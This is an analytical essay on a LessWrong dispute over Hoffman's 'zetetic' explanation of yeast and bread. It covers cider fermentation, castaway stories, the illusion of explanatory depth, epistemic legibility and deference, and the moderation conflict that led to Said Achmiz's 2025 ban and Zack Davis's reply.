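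Cider makers in western England, Normandy and northern Spain have long used spontaneous fermentation, which means fermenting apple juice without adding yeast. Yeast species that tolerate little alcohol usually start the process, and hardier *Saccharomyces* yeasts take over as the alcohol rises. Many of the *Saccharomyces* yeasts come from the press and the barrels, which helps explain why a mill gets steadier results than a kitchen. Bread yeast will ferment apple juice too. The University of Rochester's *Baker's yeast* (2021) treats baker's yeast and brewer's yeast as two names for one species, *Saccharomyces cerevisiae*, so the website's warning against bread yeast is about which strain tastes better.

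Hoffman was therefore right that people can make hard cider from apples alone. But whole apples left in a bowl will rot. The maker has to crush them, press out the juice and then keep air away from it, or bacteria will turn the alcohol into vinegar. A reader might guess that the apples need crushing, because Hoffman explains that microbes have much more to eat once grain is ground, but nothing in the essay would lead the reader to keep air out. The essay gives readers a good reason to try making cider, but someone working from it alone would probably not enjoy the result.

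Even so, Said goes too far in concluding that the explanation adds nothing. He had recommended his vanilla extract recipe because, he said, most people don't realise they can make the extract at home. A reader who learns that apple juice will ferment by itself has gained something similar, and can look up the rest.

### Castaways and time travellers

Said's first complaint was that the essay held up castaways and time travellers as models while asking for explanations that connect with ordinary life. He found this contradictory, because hardly anything is further from ordinary life than shipwreck or time travel. He also thought the stories encouraged self-deception, because an author who describes someone reinventing a technology only has to make the story fun to read and never has to make the technology work.

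After Said objected that an author decides who succeeds in such stories, Vaniver defended them more carefully. He argued that a story can propose an experiment that people can reason about but not run, such as sending a scientist and someone with less understanding of their own culture into the past to see who copes better. He compared this with proof by contradiction, in which a mathematician learns something true by working out what would follow from a false assumption, such as that the square root of 2 is a fraction.

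Said dismissed the comparison because formal systems are a very different case. For everyday matters, he proposed that a question about what would have happened is meaningful to the extent that a person can turn it into a question about what did happen in the same situation, what happened in similar ones, or what will happen if somebody tries. Questions about mashing potatoes with a whisk meet this standard. None of these substitutions is possible for time travel, so he thought that no claim about it can be meaningfully true or false.

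This objection is too strict, because a chemist can say with confidence that a time traveller would need a very hot fire to smelt iron. But it is sound against using the stories as evidence about who would succeed. Vaniver also called Robinson Crusoe a fictional member of a real class. Said asked what the class was, and said that a writer who uses a fictional example should name the class and give as many real members of it as possible. Vaniver also said that a programmer opening a blank file is doing something similar to Crusoe, which Said found absurd.

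Real cases give Hoffman only partial support. Alexander Selkirk, a sailor who spent more than four years alone on a Pacific island from 1704, made himself clothes from goatskins. But his father was a tanner and shoemaker, so he may have relied more on a trade he had seen at home than on general resourcefulness. The explorers Robert Burke and William Wills died in the Australian interior in 1861 after living largely on nardoo, a fern that the local Yandruwandha people ate safely. Earl and McCleary (1994), in *Mystery of the poisoned expedition*, argue that the explorers prepared it wrongly, so an enzyme in it could still destroy vitamin B1. The Yandruwandha didn't need to know about the vitamin for their procedure to work. Burke and Wills could see that they were wasting away on a plentiful food but couldn't work out why.

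About seven years after the essay, Hoffman returned to the argument and agreed that the stories are bad examples of how people ordinarily manage their lives. He had used them because good examples of people investigating their surroundings are rare in literature, which tends toward drama. He mentioned *Calumet K*, a novel about a man solving problems at work that Ayn Rand had singled out, and Eliyahu Goldratt's business novels. As a teenager, he had come across few things closer to the attitude he wanted to recommend than the castaway stories. His real examples, Feynman and early metalworking, came in the essay's next paragraph. He said that if he were writing the essay now, he would make the distinction much more explicit and might even make it the main point.

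Said thought this didn't go far enough. In his view, there is "to a first approximation" no mindset that solves problems like Crusoe's, and people believe in one only because they have read stories about it. Hoffman had compared himself to someone who describes a past addiction to pastries before recommending fresh fruit for breakfast. Said preferred to compare him to a heroin addict, who shouldn't conclude that he needs a healthier way to take opiates. But when Hoffman wondered whether he should spend time with curious car mechanics and inventors instead of posting on LessWrong, Said called it an excellent idea and said he hoped to read about it.

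Neither of them offered evidence that such a general skill does or doesn't exist, but much of Hoffman's case doesn't depend on there being one. Knowing how yeast lives could help a baker improvise with dough even if it didn't help them repair a car. His more ambitious claim, that these explanations affirm people's competence to explore the world at large, would be weaker if there were no general skill.

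### Four possible benefits

Another commenter found Hoffman's paragraph on empowerment a little vague and listed four things that might make zetetic explanations good:

- **Pleasure.** People may simply enjoy them. The commenter thought that this alone could justify writing more of them, if enough people did.
- **Testing what one is told.** The commenter accepted this benefit but thought it minor, because not every subject suits such an explanation and people have to make up their minds about a lot of science without one.
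- **Discovery.** People who only follow instructions can only do what others have done before. But the commenter doubted that this one essay would enable anyone to create a useful new fermented food, which would take much more knowledge of the same kind.
- **General wisdom.** Understanding bread might slightly improve a person's understanding of biology, nutrition and innovation, and many such gains might add up. The commenter called this "a nice story" and wasn't convinced.

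Said's objection applies least to pleasure, since he agrees that such writing is entertaining and objects only when readers take it for more than that. The cider dispute supports the commenter's view of discovery, because the essay was enough to suggest an experiment but not enough to make it go well. Nobody in the thread gave evidence for general wisdom, which would be the hardest of the four benefits to test.

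A reply to the list suggested starting from the problem that Hoffman wanted to solve. People often learn facts in isolation, so they may not realise that they already know enough to deal with a difficulty, or may not notice the difficulty. A person who knows that yeast makes alcohol and that fruit contains sugar may still never have thought of putting the two together. Helping people make such connections is a more modest benefit than invention, and Said's question only partly covers it.

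### The illusion of explanatory depth

Said's charge of insight porn assumes that people can feel they understand something when they don't. Psychologists have good evidence for this. Rozenblit and Keil (2002), in *The misunderstood limits of folk science*, asked people how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, flush toilets and locks. They started with 16 graduate students at Yale, then repeated the study with 33 undergraduates.

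The participants first learned to use a seven-point scale and rated their understanding of 48 items. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how some of these worked and rated themselves again. Next they answered a question that required understanding the mechanism, such as how a helicopter goes from hovering to flying forwards, and gave another rating. Finally, they read a short expert explanation and rated both their original knowledge in light of it and their current understanding of the device.

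Rozenblit and Keil found that people rated their understanding of devices lower after trying to explain them. The researchers called the initial overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. In further experiments, they found a similar fall for natural phenomena, such as the tides, and a smaller one for facts, such as the capitals of countries, but none for the plots of films or for procedures, such as how to bake chocolate chip cookies.

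The result for procedures favours Said. People seem to judge fairly well whether they know a recipe, but badly whether they know how something works. So a reader of the yeast account may be right to think they can mix a starter but wrong to think they understand fermentation.

But Rozenblit and Keil didn't compare styles of explanation. Their participants felt they understood the devices better after reading the expert's account, but nobody asked them to explain a device again or to repair one. That feeling could have reflected real learning or been a new illusion, and the same doubt applies to someone who has just finished Hoffman's essay. A zetetic explanation might strengthen the illusion, because a smooth story about the past is easy to follow. It might also weaken the illusion by giving readers a chain of reasons to check, as it did for the reader who got stuck on the microbes.

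## Checking, trusting and criticising

Hoffman's essay is about teaching and doesn't mention legibility or deference. The link to those subjects comes from the comments, where readers argued about how to tell a sound explanation from a merely convincing one, and from other LessWrong users' writing about how authors can make their claims easy to check.

### Two meanings of legibility

The political scientist James C. Scott popularised the term "legibility" in *Seeing Like a State* (1998). For Scott, a state makes a society legible by simplifying it until officials who have never lived there can count, tax and manage it. Surnames, land registers and standard measures help with this. German foresters simplified forests in the same way by planting rows of a single species, which were easy to inventory but did badly after the first generation of trees. MacIver (2019) puts Scott's book first on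 a reading list about what he calls the "legibility war", a conflict over how people make one another intelligible.

In *Epistemic Legibility* (2022), Elizabeth Van Nostrand borrows Scott's word "legibility" to mean the traits that make a text easy to check. One of her examples gives a figure for England's GDP in 1700, with a reference for the tax records and the method used to interpret them. The claim is very legible even though she made up the number. "Historically, England was rich" is not legible, and "Historically, England was richer than France" is somewhere in between. When a legible claim is wrong, someone can say why. In the LessWrong version, she sums this up by saying that being easy to argue with is a virtue, separate from being correct.

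The yeast example shows the difference between the two senses. Packaged yeast makes baking legible in Scott's sense, because a factory manager can schedule production without knowing much about dough. Hoffman wanted people who eat bread to have the understanding that the manager can do without. His account is only partly legible in Van Nostrand's sense. His claim that yeast is already on the flour is specific enough to test, but he gives no name or reference for the one about isolating yeast. A text can also be legible without being zetetic. A reference for the tax records helps readers find them, but doesn't explain how anyone thought of using tax records to estimate GDP.

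Scott's book also helps explain Hoffman's remark that his essay praised "episteme done right over metis". *Episteme* is Greek for knowledge of general principles that a person can state and justify. *Metis* originally meant cunning, and Scott uses it for know-how that people gain through practice and find hard to write down, such as a baker's feel for when dough has risen enough. Hoffman added that he was including metis about pretending to have episteme. He seems to have meant the knack of sounding as if one understands a theory, which his chemistry course had encouraged.

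Scott largely defends metis against planners with tidy theories. Hoffman values theory, but unlike those planners he wants it to stay connected to things like flour and water, and he criticises school science because it doesn't. But someone who accepted only knowledge that came with reasons would have rejected the Yandruwandha's method of preparing nardoo, which was safe even though they used no biochemistry. Still, metis is hard to check from a page, since the reader can only try it or trust the person who has it.

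### Whether a reader can stop deferring

One commenter on Hoffman's essay compared reasoning to a staircase. Someone who sees only the top step can't tell how anyone got there, and might as well be listening to priests in a temple. Seeing the whole staircase lets them examine each step for cracks, and they may find a turning that others missed. This suggests an argument for zetetic explanation: readers who are shown the steps can check them, so they don't need to defer to the author.

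The commenter's example was a series of posts by Yudkowsky on free will. Said replied that he found it "rather confused" and one of the few unconvincing parts of Yudkowsky's main essays. His reply showed the kind of independence the commenter hoped for, but also that two people can examine the same steps of reasoning and disagree about whether they are sound.

Checking each step also leaves more doubt than the argument suggests. If a reader is 95% sure of each of ten steps, and the doubts are independent, the reader should be only about 60% sure of a conclusion that depends on all ten. Hoffman's account is less fragile than this, because a mistake about prehistoric porridge wouldn't affect his recipe for a starter. But he also chose which steps to include, so a reader could confirm everything he says about grain and still not learn that some bakers used fruit.

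Said cited "Epistemic Learned Helplessness", an essay by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, to show that an explanation can be very convincing and still be total nonsense. Alexander describes reading Immanuel Velikovsky's eccentric theories of ancient history and finding them obviously correct. He then read the rebuttals, which seemed just as obviously correct, and then the replies to the rebuttals, which won him over again. He concluded that in a field where he can't tell good arguments from bad ones, he should ignore the arguments and believe the experts. This problem applies more to Hoffman's guesses about prehistory than to his starter, which a reader can test at home.

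Few readers will go even that far. In the dispute over cider, none of the commenters reported trying to make it from apples alone. They looked up websites and argued about their contents, which meant deferring to someone other than Hoffman. The commenter who listed four possible benefits of zetetic explanations didn't expect them to be important to how he filtered out fake science.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, has a more promising answer in *Minimal-trust investigations* (2021). He admits that most of his beliefs rest largely on trusting other people. He brushes his teeth twice a day, for example, but has never read a study of brushing and has no idea what is in toothpaste. He recommends suspending that trust for a few claims and studying the case for and against each one in depth. This takes far too long for most beliefs. But someone who has done it a few times has seen which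 people and institutions turned out to be reliable, and can use that experience to decide whom to trust about everything else.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum warned that such investigators also need to keep a sense of proportion about what their findings show and engage productively with counterarguments. Someone who finds one wrong date in a book hasn't shown that the whole book is worthless.

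Van Nostrand's "epistemic spot checks" are a quicker version of the same idea. She checks some of a book's claims before spending much time on it, to rule out work that is obviously wrong. Hoffman's account suits this method because it makes many separate claims. A reader who checked two of them would find that he is largely right about the microbes on flour, but that his suggestion about cider leaves out essential steps. That reader might then trust his general picture but get instructions elsewhere. A zetetic explanation can therefore help readers decide when to defer, though it doesn't remove the need to do so.

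Said was doing something similar when he asked Hoffman about other ways to leaven dough, and whether he could answer without consulting Wikipedia. If Hoffman didn't know, Said argued, readers had an excellent reason to distrust the rest of the essay. He worried about "Gell-Mann amnesia", in which people notice a newspaper's mistakes on subjects they know about and then believe it on everything else. Vaniver thought this went too far, because people will be able to say very little if they have to be experts on a whole topic to touch on part of it. Said replied that it is often good to limit what people can say, because much of it would otherwise be nonsense.

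### What critics owe authors

On a public forum, one critic can check a claim for everyone who reads the comments. The thread under Hoffman's essay turned into a long argument about how much work a critic should do.

Ben Pace, a LessWrong moderator, agreed with Said that standards online were too low. But he found Said's first three comments snarky, and thought they demanded a lot of work from Hoffman while offering little in return. He wanted critics to share the interpretive labour, the effort of working out what someone meant before answering them. He believed comments like these had helped drive good writers away from the old LessWrong.

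Said answered that defending an idea is the author's job. He argued that ideas are plentiful but scrutiny is scarce, so requiring every criticism to be a substantial essay would mostly lead people to say nothing. In his view, a short comment can point out something others missed, or show readers with a private doubt that they aren't alone. Another user replied that criticisms are plentiful too. A third had searched the thread for good criticism from Said and found mostly miscommunication.

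Hoffman thought they were solving the wrong problem. He objected to sarcasm, exaggerated versions of his claims and criticisms he had to guess at, not to high standards. He wrote that he would have been happy if someone had commented that two of his claims seemed to contradict each other, because he could then have corrected any misreading.

Said doubted that interpretive labour helped. Pace had spent hours summarising Said's views, and Said thought the result was a caricature. Ikaxas pointed out that Pace would have had the same misunderstanding without writing the summary, and that Said could now correct it. Said later recommended that a critic who is only moderately confident should state the assumed meaning, starting with "Assuming you meant", and then explain why it is wrong. That is very close to what Hoffman had asked for. Said and Hoffman still disagreed about critics who feel certain.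 Said would let them reply directly, even though a critic can be certain and mistaken.

About a week after Pace's first long comment, the moderators gave Said an official warning for causing "a significant number of negative experiences" for others. A second warning would bring a one-month suspension.

Later in 2018, Hoffman told Said that he had worried about pushing back too hard. He had sensed that something was wrong on LessWrong and that Said's behaviour was "a legitimate immune response" to it, although he still considered the response to his own post a false positive. He could now describe the problem better. People were treating their groups' stated ambitions as what the groups actually did, and Said was one of the few who consistently objected.

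### The ban and the reply to it

In August 2025, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, banned Said for three years. His announcement, *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)* (2025), uses the yeast thread as an example of Said at his worst. Said's first comment quoted Hoffman's phrases about ordinary life and about Robinson Crusoe, and added only "Hm." Habryka thinks readers take such a comment as an unspoken accusation that the author has broken some norm. In his account, the author then writes a long answer and Said dismisses it. When someone asks what standard Said is applying, Said denies that he is judging anyone.

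Habryka's case fits this pattern better than it fits any one comment. A critic can ask questions without asserting anything and can leave at any time, while the author usually feels obliged to respond. Habryka guesses that answering a critical comment well takes about five times as long as writing it. A persistent critic can therefore exhaust almost any author, however good the author's work is. Habryka also argues that authors can't just ignore Said, who had written that an author who leaves simple requests for clarification unanswered "should be interpreted as ignorant".

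The yeast thread partly fits the pattern. Hoffman stopped answering Said and announced that he would delete similar comments on future posts. Habryka mentions this plan, but not the update in which Hoffman wrote that he hadn't carried it out because mistakes could be harmful.

Habryka also quotes a more recent and harsher verdict from Hoffman, who called Said Achmiz rude, dismissive of other people's feelings about insults and sensitive to insults himself. Hoffman thought Achmiz demanded rigour with no sense of proportion, but gave him credit for his work on GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong. In his reply to the ban, Achmiz accused Habryka of severe dishonesty for leaving out Hoffman's appreciative comment from 2018. Habryka answered that he had quoted Hoffman's most recent summary, and that Hoffman did not, overall, favour a ban.

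In May 2026, Zack M. Davis, a friend of Said's, published a reply of about 18,000 words, *Comment on "Banning Said Achmiz"* (Davis, 2026). Davis argues that the "Hm." made the substantive point that skills in fantasy stories are a poor model for teaching real ones. Habryka complains that Said dismissed Hoffman's answers as insufficient but never considers whether they were. He treats Said's objection about cider the same way. Davis writes that if Said was applying the wrong standard, someone could have argued that.

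This is Davis's best point, and Hoffman's later admission that castaway stories were bad examples supports it. But Said had to explain the "Hm." in a further comment, which supports Hoffman's complaint about having to guess. Davis recalls that Hoffman once emailed him two passages from Davis's own writing, followed only by a row of question marks. Davis thanked him and explained the tension between the passages. The two were already corresponding, however, and an author may take the same treatment less kindly from a stranger.

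Habryka also claims that Said refused to do much "cognitive labor" in the rest of the thread. Said counts more than a dozen further comments of his own there about the essay itself, totalling almost 6,000 words. Davis adds that Habryka called one of them "a great comment" at the time and suggested turning it into a post. Habryka's claim is wrong as worded. But Said spent most of those words explaining his own position, and Pace had complained that he did too little to work out Hoffman's.

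Davis also thinks the ban was unnecessary, because authors could already block a user from commenting on their posts, and eight had blocked Said. Habryka answers that Said kept calling for other users to censure authors who did this, even after the moderators had limited how often he could comment. Davis went through the comments in question and found them reasonable.

Habryka claimed that many top authors gave Said as a top reason for not wanting to post or comment on LessWrong. He included Scott Alexander in a list of discouraged authors, but Alexander told Davis that he had no direct opinion of Said. Davis found several users who disliked Said's comments, but only one clear case of Said deterring someone from posting. Duncan Sabien had withheld an essay from LessWrong because of him. Habryka says that he would have made the same decision even if no prominent author had complained.

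Vaniver, who had tried to mediate in 2018, defended the moderators in the comments on Davis's post. He pointed out that the Royal Society had considered social graces important and had managed its members' feelings to keep them contributing. In his view, Said and Davis give some downsides of criticism no weight, while he and Habryka think a forum has to weigh them against the benefits. Davis holds that whether a comment hurts has no bearing on whether it is true or relevant. Both can be right, since a true comment may still drive a writer away. Habryka believed something like this had happened to Hoffman, and named the yeast thread as one of two conflicts that seemed to have made him leave. But Hoffman published more than 20 posts on LessWrong in the two years after that thread.
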